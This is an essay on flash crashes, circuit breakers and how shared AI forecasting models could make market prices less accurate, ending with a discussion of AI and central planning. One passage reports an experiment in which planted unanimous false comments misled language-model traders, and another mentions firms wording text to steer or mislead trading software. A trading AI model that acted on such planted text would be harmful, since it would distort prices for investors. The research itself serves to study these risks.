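The E-mini market often traded more than $200 billion a day, so the fund company's order was only about 2% of a normal day's trading. To explain how an order that small could crash the stock market, *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* argues that researchers should judge an order's size by each market's own pace of trading instead of by the clock. By that measure, it finds that the imbalances behind five crashes, including the one in 2010, were large enough to have caused them. Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation in which a sale like this one could produce a flash crash in an already nervous market.

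Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) puts more weight on a broken link between markets. Normally, if the E-mini is cheaper than SPY, a fund that holds the same index, traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes. This lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this trading nearly stopped just before the crash, and that the first shares to lose the link were the first to fall. At the worst point, a trader could have bought the index in Chicago for over 1% less than it sold for in New York. The fund company kept selling in Chicago anyway, which Yueshen and Menkveld estimate cost it an extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million. They call their evidence that the broken link caused the crash "suggestive", which seems right because the fear that drove buyers away could also have stopped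 traders from closing the gap.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, blame the crash on order toxicity, roughly market makers' risk of adverse selection. They estimate it by dividing trading into blocks of equal volume and measuring how one-sided each block is. If sellers started 7,000 trades in a block of 10,000 and buyers started 3,000, the imbalance is 40%. Their measure, the average imbalance over recent blocks, rose in the hours and days before the crash, which suggests it could have served as a warning.

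Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN reached its record high only after the crash and was a poor predictor of volatility. Easley and colleagues (2014) replied that their critics had tested a method they did not recommend. Andersen and Bondarenko also report in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that VPIN adds no predictive power beyond current trading volume and volatility. That is the right test for a warning measure, because any trader can already watch volume and volatility.

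The best-known suspect is Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who practised spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, his program placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price and changed them more than 81,000 times to keep them from being filled. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the book. Sarao admitted that he contributed to the imbalance, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he later got a year of home detention instead of prison because he helped the government find other cheats.

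Although Sarao was guilty, the fund company's sale is a better explanation for the crash, since it involved real contracts that someone had to buy while the price was falling. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and the court found that he had manipulated the same market on at least 11 other days without a comparable crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship with later price changes. He may still have made buyers more nervous.

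Aldrich and colleagues question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the public later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could finally tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the pause and the labels came too close together to separate their effects.

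### Later cases

As in Kyle's model, market makers assume that part of any unusual selling reflects bad news, so a big sale by someone with no special information lowers the price more than it should. In the 2010 flash crash, other traders' programs then reacted to the lower price by selling or shutting down, which lowered it further. Later flash crashes followed similar steps but started differently.

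On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1% within a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly once it was clear the report was false. Some programs had probably traded on the words of the tweet. Traders who hadn't seen the tweet saw only a sudden fall, and had good reason to suspect that others knew something. Prices recovered easily because people had a specific claim to check, unlike in the 2010 crash.

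A similar event occurred in the market for American government bonds on 15 October 2014, but this time the price shot up before it came back down. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by five agencies, found that the only notable news was a slightly weak report on retail sales at 8:30 a.m., more than an hour before the wildest trading, which took place between 9:33 and 9:45. Over the whole day, the yield on ten-year bonds moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points, equivalent to a price change of roughly 3%.

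According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, banks offered few or no prices for six minutes that morning. Unlike the E-mini's order book, though, this one never emptied. *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, notes that trading was continuous and reached record volumes, and that traders' overall holdings barely changed during those 12 minutes. Fast firms made well over half of the trades. Investigators found several large transactions beforehand but no sign that any of them had caused the swing, which suggests that a flash crash can happen without a large, badly executed sale.

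On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon regained most of the loss. It was just after midnight in London, so few of the people who normally trade the pound were at work. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found no single cause. The CME paused trading in sterling futures as a safeguard, but this may have contributed to the fall by causing dealers' programs that relied on the futures price to stop quoting prices for the pound itself.

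### What better forecasters would change

No official body appears to have attributed a flash crash in 2025 or 2026 to AI trading, so these older cases are the best guide to how AI forecasters might behave in one.

Better estimates of what companies are worth would have made little difference in the 2010 flash crash, because traders already knew that Accenture, which briefly traded at one cent, was worth far more. They didn't know whether the prices on their screens were correct, whether someone else had seen terrible news, or whether the exchange would let their trades stand. An AI forecaster could help with the second question by searching the world's news in seconds and reporting that there was no such news.

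The false tweet shows how much that could be worth. Suppose a real attack on the White House would have cut share prices by 10%. A fall of 1% then implies that traders saw a 10% chance that the report was true. A forecaster that noticed no other journalist reporting explosions might have put the chance at 2%. It would have valued shares only 0.2% below their earlier price, and could have expected to make about 0.8% by buying after the fall.

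A forecaster also needs money and patience to stop a crash. The fast firms of 2010 sold whatever they bought within minutes, but a hedge fund that was confident about value could have held E-minis until the next day. The reward for buying was large, because the fund company's extra costs of $99 million or more went to whoever bought from it. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the risk of a flash crash rises with the number of fast traders who use up waiting orders relative to the number of slower traders with a view about value. AI forecasters who traded on value would lower that ratio, and those who only traded faster would raise it.

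The simplest improvement would be to have the seller's program track the order book as well as the volume. It would then have slowed its selling as buyers left. This requires a better rule than selling 9% of the last minute's volume, but not superhuman forecasting.

On the other hand, an AI that is good at spotting danger may leave the market sooner. A market maker who expects a crash in five minutes should cancel its buy orders now, and if enough firms do that, the crash comes early. Suppose 20 market makers each have a 10% chance of deciding that conditions are too dangerous. The chance that more than half of them leave together is less than one in a million if they decide independently, but 10% if they all rely on the same model. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar strategies caused one another losses by selling at the same time.

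INSEAD Knowledge suggests warning investors when prices in different markets begin to diverge, which might give them three to ten minutes to prepare. Such a warning would help a large seller who could wait. But market makers would get it too, and the obvious way for them to prepare is to stop buying.

### Pauses and price bands

After the 2010 crash, the CME Group (2010) credited its pause with the recovery and urged regulators to require similar pauses in share trading, along with uniform price limits and an end to stub quotes. American regulators banned stub quotes later that year. They also introduced pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 began replacing them with price bands.

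A price band stops a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture's shares, at $39.98, could not have traded much below $38 without a pause, let alone at a cent. When bad news justifies a larger fall, the price may take a few minutes longer to reflect it, which is a small drawback by comparison.

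The whole stock market also pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the trading day is nearly over. This happened four times in March 2020, as the COVID pandemic spread. Prices did not bounce back as they had in 2010, and on three of the four days the index closed more than 7% down, because the bad news was real. A pause gives people time to judge whether prices are wrong, but it doesn't reverse a justified fall.

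Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that the spread of trading across many venues helped explain the extreme prices of 2010. He expected the new rules to help but thought another crash with a different trigger was still possible. One came on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times that day, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and some of these funds traded at 20% or more below the value of their holdings. Traders would normally have bought the funds and sold the shares, but they couldn't do so reliably while trading in one or the other kept pausing. The bands prevented prices of a cent, but the pauses also cut the link between markets that Menkveld and Yueshen consider important.

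China had a worse experience with market-wide pauses. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, prices fell 5% within a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the market could close, and prices reached the 7% limit almost at once. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Because the two limits were so close, investors had good reason to sell quickly, and a program that could predict the closure would have sold even earlier.

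## Markets in which many traders use the same AI models

Anyone could see that Accenture's shares were underpriced when they traded at a cent during the 2010 flash crash, but it is harder to notice that a share trading at £55 is worth only £50. Asking an AI forecaster won't help a suspicious trader if the same forecaster's advice to other traders pushed the price to £55, because its estimate will contain the same error.

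### Whether AI agents can pool their clues

A market with only AI agents could still work well if each agent had its own information and learned from the others' trades. Galanis tested this in January 2026 with 1,772 small prediction markets. Eight language models traded in teams of three, in the roles that Ann, Ben and Cara played earlier. Each team's combined clues always revealed what the contract would pay.

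The markets had four levels of difficulty. All three countries met their sales targets at every level except medium, where the third country missed its target. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets that ended within 10p of the correct price, first for the four most capable teams in January and then for newer models that Galanis tested in April.

| Difficulty | Contract pays £1 if | Median price of the winning contract | Best January teams | April models |
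|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries succeed | almost £1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | all three succeed | almost £1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | all three succeed | 73p | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | exactly two succeed | 50p | 22% | 17% |

In the hardest markets, each agent knew the results for two of three countries, and the contract paid £1 only if exactly two had succeeded. Ann knew that the second and third countries had succeeded but didn't know about the first, so she valued the contract at 50p. Ben knew that the first and third had succeeded, so he also valued it at 50p and left the price alone. Cara knew that the first and second had succeeded, and had to infer the third result from Ben's decision not to trade. If the third country had failed, Ben would have known that the second had succeeded, because Ann would have priced the contract at zero if both had failed. He would then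 have bought until the price reached £1. Since he didn't, Cara could conclude that all three countries had succeeded and the contract was worthless.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. The January models could describe the puzzle when asked separately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. The April models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were confidently wrong in only 10% of the hardest markets, compared with 30% for all the January teams, but they left the price near 50p in two thirds of these markets. Leaving it there is safer for the agents but no help to anyone trying to learn from the price. Models released since then may do better.

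More capable teams made smaller errors on average, mainly because they avoided a few markets in which the price ended up at the wrong extreme, but the error in the median market was no smaller. An agent's profit depended on being more capable than its rivals. Galanis estimates that an agent that gained one point on a general index of ability would earn about £10 more per market if the other two agents stayed the same, but only about £3 more if they also gained a point.

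Eight of the teams used one model and four mixed several. A wider spread of ability within a team did not change errors on average or in the median market, and reduced them only in the worst fifth of markets. This is weak evidence against diversity because Galanis measured differences in ability, not in the kinds of mistakes the models made, and the clues contained no errors for another model to correct.

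*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (2026) similarly concludes on theoretical grounds that when traders use algorithms to learn which signals matter, the price leaves out some of their private information.

### What averaging can't remove

Real clues do contain errors. Suppose n traders each forecast what a share is worth, and each forecast has an error variance of σ². If r is the correlation between any two traders' errors, then

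variance of the average forecast's error = σ² · (r + (1 − r) / n)

The second term shrinks towards zero as more traders join, but the first doesn't change. You can think of r as the part of each trader's error that all traders share. The table shows how far the average forecast typically is from the truth if each individual forecast is typically wrong by £10.

| Number of traders | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.6 |
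|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.00 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 10 | £3.20 | £4.40 | £8.00 |
| 100 | £1.00 | £3.30 | £7.80 |
| Unlimited | £0 | £3.20 | £7.70 |

If the correlation between traders' errors is 0.1, the average forecast of even a million traders is only about as accurate as that of ten independent ones. If the correlation is 0.6, it is less accurate than that of two.

Market prices might therefore become less accurate when traders switch to a better forecaster. Suppose human traders' estimates are typically wrong by £20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. The average estimate of a large crowd will be wrong by about £6.30. If all the traders switch to AI forecasts that are typically wrong by only £10, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average will be wrong by about £7.70. At that correlation, the AI forecasts' typical error would have to be below about £8.20 for the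 switch to make the average more accurate.

### A clue that many traders share

*Shared Private Signal and Information Aggregation* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared AI signal to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Traders can do no research, pay for a signal of their own, or pay for an AI's signal, which is identical for everyone who buys it. The errors in traders' own signals are unrelated and cancel out in the price, but the AI's error does not, because all its buyers share it.

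Suppose every trader buys one of the two clues, a trader's own clue is typically wrong by 1, and risk aversion and the noise in supply are the same as in the earlier examples. Wang's equations then give the typical error of someone who infers the payoff from the price.

| Share of traders using the AI's clue | AI typically wrong by 1.41 | AI typically wrong by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
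| 50% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| All | 1.47 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the AI's error is half the size of a person's, yet the price is much less accurate when everyone uses the AI than when nobody does. The comparison overstates how accurate the price would be without the AI, because people's errors are never completely unrelated. Still, when everyone uses the AI, the price's error is almost exactly the AI's own, because nothing is left to correct it.

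Wang also finds that when the AI's clue becomes cheaper, the market price stays exactly as informative as before, as long as some traders still go without research. More people buy the AI's clue, which makes the price a better guide, so some traders who did their own research stop paying for it. This continues until the loss of their research cancels out the improvement.

This balancing no longer works once every trader has one clue or the other. From then on, if the AI's clue is less precise than people's own, making it cheaper makes the price less informative. This could not happen in Grossman and Stiglitz's version of the model, because its informed traders all received the same signal, so there was no independent research to lose.

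With the same costs, a market can end up with most traders doing their own research or with most using the AI. A trader who has the AI's clue can recognise its effect on the price and allow for it, while other traders can't. If few people do their own research, the clue can therefore become more valuable as more people buy it, which makes them less likely to stop buying it.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

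These results depend on how correlated the errors of different traders' AIs are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the rest. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models would not have reduced it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, much closer to the example's 0.6 than to its 0.1.

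Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and whether the same company made both models had no significant effect. If that is right, a trader can't avoid the common error just by switching to another company's model. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the trend could depend on one or two unusual models.

Similarly, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models given trading questions with no contact between them still make the same mistake of being too optimistic. It also cites a study of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

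*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) had AI models play the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Leading models' choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while weaker models' choices were almost uncorrelated. With 11 players, volatility measured 1.00 when all were weak models, the same as if they had chosen at random. It fell to 0.89 when one player was a leading model, but rose to 1.60 when six were. So a good strategy for picking the less crowded side stopped working when too many players used it.

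Agreement among the models does no harm if they are right. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models received an accurate signal of the asset's value and traded alongside noise traders. The price stayed closer to that value as the models' share of the trading increased.

The researchers then showed every model eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. When only language models were trading, price errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% without the false comments to between 42% and 68% with them, depending on the model. The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous and the models had no other source to check. In a real market, someone would usually deny a false report, although a model might not find the denial in time.

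### Whether language models follow one another

Herding usually means that many traders take the same side at once because they share signals, models or rules. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) studied the narrower question of whether a trader ignores private information to follow the market. They wanted to know if AI would calm what Keynes called "animal spirits", the spontaneous optimism that can feed a bubble.

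One study used four language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run in 2009 with 32 financial professionals. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The professionals fully followed their own clues in 46–51% of decisions, depending on the version of the game. The language models did so in 61–97% of decisions on average, and they never followed the crowd.

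This is partly a failure to learn from other people's trades. Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a case in which four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 if its own clue was good and 30 if it was bad, as though the earlier trades had never happened. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases, but it was prepared to sell if its clue was bad.

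When Hansen and Lee gave the models instructions on how to make the best decision, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of laboratory money. A trading firm would prefer the models with these instructions, so models used in practice may not show the same reluctance to herd. The models in these tests are also now old.

Even the cautious version would protect a market only if the agents' clues were independent. If 1,000 agents all get their clues from one model's analysis of a company's accounts, each can follow its own clue, ignore everyone else, and still buy at the same moment as the others. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave this possibility out of their study. Their results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because agents can make the same mistakes without imitating one another.

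One of the Federal Reserve tests shows how odd such a shared mistake could be. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the models followed their clues 99% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, that share fell to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models traded directly against their clues. Human traders have strange habits too, but these tend to vary from person to person.

There is little evidence yet from real markets. *Unanimously Bullish* cites a study which found that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. That is what one would expect if investors were relying on the same advice. But, as with Stanco and Chung's comparison of trading before and after the launch, the chatbot's answers may not have caused the change.

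### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Traders can end up with the same positions without using the same software. The quantitative funds mentioned earlier, which lost money together in August 2007, picked shares by statistical rules. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises the standard account, by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in which one or more large portfolios had to reduce their positions quickly. The resulting price changes also hit funds that had no formal connection to the sellers but had built similar portfolios.

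These funds bought shares they expected to do well and sold borrowed shares they expected to do badly, which is called selling short. Suppose a fund has £1 billion of its investors' money, holds £4 billion of shares and is short another £4 billion. A rival with similar positions then has to close them quickly. Its sales push the shares the fund holds down by 2%, and its purchases push the shares the fund is short up by 2%. The fund loses £80 million on each side, a total of 16% of its investors' money, although nothing has happened to any of the companies.

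The fund now has £840 million. To bring its positions back to four times its capital, it has to sell £560 million of the first group and buy £720 million of the second. These trades move prices further in the same direction and cause losses at the next fund.

Each manager in 2007 could believe their strategy was independent, because nobody could see how many others had arrived at the same one. AI could increase this overlap, since a few models might suggest similar portfolios to thousands of investors. A fund that borrows nothing can wait for prices to recover, but shared opinions become much more dangerous when investors are in debt or bound by a rule that forces them to sell.

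### Crowding, forced selling and false news

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tries to separate these effects by simulating automated wealth management. AI advisers choose stocks for their clients, check each portfolio's risk every day and trade without waiting for approval. Kohli based the similarity of the advisers' opinions on Ross and colleagues' estimate and on the market shares of AI chatbots, one of which had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026. However many clients the advisers served, their opinions were only as varied as those of about two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly across a very large number of AI providers would have raised that number to only 3.5.

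Shared opinions caused crowding in individual shares but hardly moved the market as a whole, because an adviser who likes one company usually buys its shares with money from selling another's. When Kohli made the advisers act more strongly on their opinions, the most extreme five-day moves in individual shares, relative to the market, grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while the most extreme falls in the whole market stayed just under 2%.

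Forced selling had a different cause. Many of the simulated advisers sold when prices became more volatile or when a client's losses passed 15%. They applied similar rules to the same prices, so they sold at the same time. When AI advisers managed 5% of the market, this selling lowered share prices by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Replacing the dominant AI provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference. Varying the risk rules, spreading each sale over five days and capping the advisers' trading under stress together reduced the fall by 63%.

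Kohli also replayed real crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, when the shares Kohli used fell by about 40%, the advisers deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis they did not make the lowest point lower, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached it.

Relying on a single provider directly threatened the whole market only in the case of false news. When Kohli fed a false pessimistic signal to the dominant provider, the market fell by about 1.05%. It fell by 0.19% when the same signal went to one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the signal, the market fell by a little over 1.2%, regardless of the number of providers.

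These figures come from a simulation in which agents follow fixed rules and trade shares in only 20 large American companies. It has no investors who deliberately buy what the advisers are selling, though it also has none who sell ahead of them. The reassuring result about shared opinions depends on the advisers' mistakes usually being about individual shares. If all the models are too optimistic about shares in general, as *Unanimously Bullish* suggests, the mistake would move the whole market, and adding more providers would do little to prevent that.

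### How long a shared signal lasts

Simonian offers a formula for how the profit from a shared signal shrinks over time. It is meant for signals that language models find in text, such as a change in the way a company's managers talk about sales:

profit at time t = initial profit · e^(−λt) · (1 − adoption)

Here λ is how quickly the signal fades as the market learns the pattern, and adoption, a number between 0 and 1, rises with the amount of money invested using similar methods. If a signal first earns 10% a year and λ is 0.3, it will earn 5.5% after two years with no adoption, and half of that if adoption has reached 0.5. Simonian's simulations suggest that modest changes in these numbers can shorten a signal's useful life from several years to less than two. But the formula and the numbers are both assumptions, so they can't show how quickly real signals fade. Holden and Subrahmanyam's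 model gives a stronger reason to expect signals to be short-lived, because in it firms with the same forecast quickly compete away its value.

Fast decay in a signal's profits hurts the trader, but it usually means the price has come to reflect the signal's information. The exception is a false pattern that many models find at once, because their users' purchases will make it seem to work until the buying stops.

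Firms can protect themselves by testing models carefully, but this is difficult because, as Simonian points out, developers keep changing them. If a firm needs three years of results to trust a signal, the model that produced it may change several times in that period. The firm could keep using an old version, but it would then fall behind rivals who upgrade.

### Prices as the dominant reading

Simonian then proposes an "algorithmic market hypothesis", that prices reflect "the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information". For example, suppose that investors with 80% of the money follow a model that values a share at £50, while the rest value it at £40. If all the investors are equally cautious and equally confident, the price will be about £48, so someone who consults it will mostly learn the model's valuation.

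Companies would then have a reason to tailor their writing to the model. Simonian imagines a biotechnology firm that changes the words it uses to describe its drug trials and sets off automatic selling before any bad news appears. Others might publish text designed to mislead the software. In an extreme case, he suggests, traders would study one another's AI systems instead of companies, and prices would no longer reflect the economy.

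That extreme seems unlikely for assets that soon pay out. A contract on next month's inflation pays £0 or £1 regardless of what the models predict, and the further traders using those models push its price from the truth, the more a dissenter can earn by trading against them. The danger is more serious for shares in a company whose profits are ten years away, because a dissenter may be right and still run out of money or clients before the price corrects.

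Simonian doesn't expect all AI systems to converge. Language models read reports and news, while other programs look for patterns in prices and trading volumes, so they will often disagree about a share's value. A program that uses only prices can't reconstruct what a language model read in a report.

### Whether prompts, data and mandates keep traders apart

A common reply to worries about shared models is that their users differ. A pension fund and a hedge fund may rent the same model but ask it different questions, give it different data and have different mandates (rules on what a fund may buy and how much risk it can take).

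Traders who use the same model still trade with each other because they have different goals. If the model predicts that a share will be risky but profitable, a hedge fund may buy it from a retired couple who used the same model but want a safer investment. This trade doesn't make the price more accurate, because both sides relied on the same forecast, and errors can cancel out only if forecasts differ.

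Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets to test how much mandates and models affect trading. The 15 agents had different amounts of cash, different holdings, and mandates ranging from preserving capital to opportunistic trading. When a company announced that it was issuing new shares, all the orders were to buy if every agent used the model Mistral and to sell if every agent used Qwen, although some agents chose not to trade.

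Markets that mixed three models were much less one-sided, which supports using a variety of models. But some models in a mixed market can trade much more than others. In one test, Li and Bandyopadhyay added an explanation to a company's announcement of job cuts. Mistral's agents then traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of all orders rose from 18% to 57%, although they were still a third of the agents. Across the repeated markets, the balance of orders shifted from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

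A second study kept the facts of six announcements the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted about a fifth of trading decisions from one family of models to another, and about a seventh in a repeat with different wording. The models were small and the markets artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets. But companies word their own announcements, and could learn which phrases attract buyers.

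The most convincing part of the reply is that clients give the same AI model different data. In Kohli's model, 40% of the variation in an adviser's opinions comes from the individual client. Raising this share to 80% would make the opinions as varied as those of six independent investors instead of two. That would make the price more accurate if clients supplied facts about companies, such as a nurse's experience of a new medical device. If they supply only their age and savings goals, the advisers' orders will differ more, but every forecast will still contain the AI model's mistake about the company.

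## Whether AI forecasts could replace market prices

If thousands of investors already rely on one AI's forecasts, they could ask the AI instead of trading. Markets would then lose their role in aggregating information, even without crashing or closing. People would lose little if the forecasts stayed accurate, but that accuracy depends on where the AI would get its facts once fewer people traded on what they know.

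The idea of doing without markets is much older than AI. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners couldn't compare different ways of making things without market prices for machines and materials. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes Oskar Lange's reply, which proposed that a planning board set prices itself, raising them during shortages and lowering them during surpluses. Hayek then objected that the board would never have the facts it needed.

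### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It turns tacit local knowledge into records that a company can copy and send elsewhere, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of them. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters now has detailed sales data.

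Their model, applied to a small café chain, has two local managers and a headquarters. Each can put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance, so they bargain over the profits afterwards. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if the bargaining fails, so she has a good reason to learn local tastes. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that option, but headquarters can coordinate the two, which may make her effort more valuable.

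Let m be the number of times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let s be the value of her effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters. The part of her reward that depends on who owns the cafés is then proportional to

m/6 if headquarters owns them

1/6 + s/2 if she owns hers

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever

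m > 1 + 3s

If s is 0.2, coordination has to make the manager's effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. In Hayek's case, only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and the café is useless without it. Owning the second café then gives headquarters nothing extra to offer her, so she should own it herself. AI changes this by letting headquarters own the knowledge as well as the café.

For a chain of N cafés whose headquarters can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

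m > (N/K) · (1 + s(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and s is 0.2. Coordination would have to make effort 12 times as valuable if headquarters could handle ten cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if it could handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

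All of this fits the argument, but most of it happened before modern AI, and large chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk. It also provides little evidence about market prices, because although Walmart plans what goes on its shelves, it still buys from suppliers and sells to customers who can go elsewhere. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a firm works only because there are market prices outside it, and that AI doesn't change this. For example, a bakery chain that buys a flour mill can still check what its flour is worth because other mills sell flour, but it couldn't do this if it owned every mill.

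In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions the prediction. He points out that a lot of tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge easy to copy, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain does and wouldn't need to belong to one. One person with AI might also do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb expects such tools to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm.

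Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but expect the benefits of coordination to matter more. Goldfarb's account is more hopeful for financial markets. For example, a nurse who has seen a new medical device fail could use AI to work out what that means for the manufacturer's shares and trade on it herself.

### What the records leave out

The economist Daron Acemoglu doubted in Project Syndicate in 2023 that even an all-powerful language model could do what Hayek thought impossible, because the knowledge Hayek had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". But the range of such knowledge is shrinking, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that modern data systems can capture some of Hayek's own examples, such as half-empty ships and surplus stock.

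Acemoglu's other point, that an economy has to create information as well as use it, is harder to answer. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates it with the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita, who had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. A very good forecaster might have predicted from the same observation that the Walkman would sell, but somebody would still have had to risk money on it before anyone could know whether the forecast was right.

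A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay replies that such arguments count against planning everything centrally, but not against an economy far more centralised than today's, which is all Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. That seems right, since markets could lose much of their role without disappearing.

Acemoglu also warns that a central authority with good information may use it badly. Stalin knew enough about Ukraine's harvests in the early 1930s to prevent a famine, but used the information to take as much grain as possible. Acemoglu worries that even without a planner, a large share of humanity might get its information from the same AI model. One chatbot already dominates worldwide use, as Kohli's figures showed.

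### A reason to tell the truth

An AI that can't find a fact in its records has to get it from somebody. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) argues that people exaggerate when their reports affect what they receive and they stake nothing on those reports. If a planner hands out steel according to stated need, every factory has a reason to overstate it. Traders, by contrast, have to back their claims with money, so someone who pays 80p for a contract they know is worth 30p loses 50p on average.

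Ova also cites a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. When a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens unless outside money is added. The theorem applies to markets as much as to planners, so it doesn't favor prices over planning. The only argument for trading is that lying costs traders money.

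Suppose a contract pays £1 if a new factory opens this year. An AI with an excellent record publishes a forecast of 80%, everyone defers to it, and the contract trades at 80p. Dina, who works for a supplier, learns that a vital machine will arrive late. Suppose the AI doesn't know this, and the delay lowers the chance of opening to 30%. A contract that pays £1 if the factory *doesn't* open costs 20p and is worth 70p to her, so she would make 50p on average by buying it.

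But the AI may already have allowed for the delay. In that case 80% is correct and she should expect to make nothing. Her expected profit on each contract is therefore

50p × the chance that the AI has missed her fact

Suppose that she won't bother to confirm the delay and open an account for less than £50.

| Chance that the AI has missed the delay | Expected profit per contract | Contracts needed to make £50 |
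|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50p | 100 |
| 50% | 25p | 200 |
| 10% | 5p | 1,000 |

If she can buy 500 contracts at 20p, she will trade in the first two cases but not in the third. The better the AI's record, the more likely she is to assume that its forecast already accounts for the machine and keep quiet. She will usually be right, but when she is wrong, the forecast stays at 80% and nobody discovers the error until the factory fails to open. Shimao found a milder version of this, in which investors with better AI traded less on their private clues.

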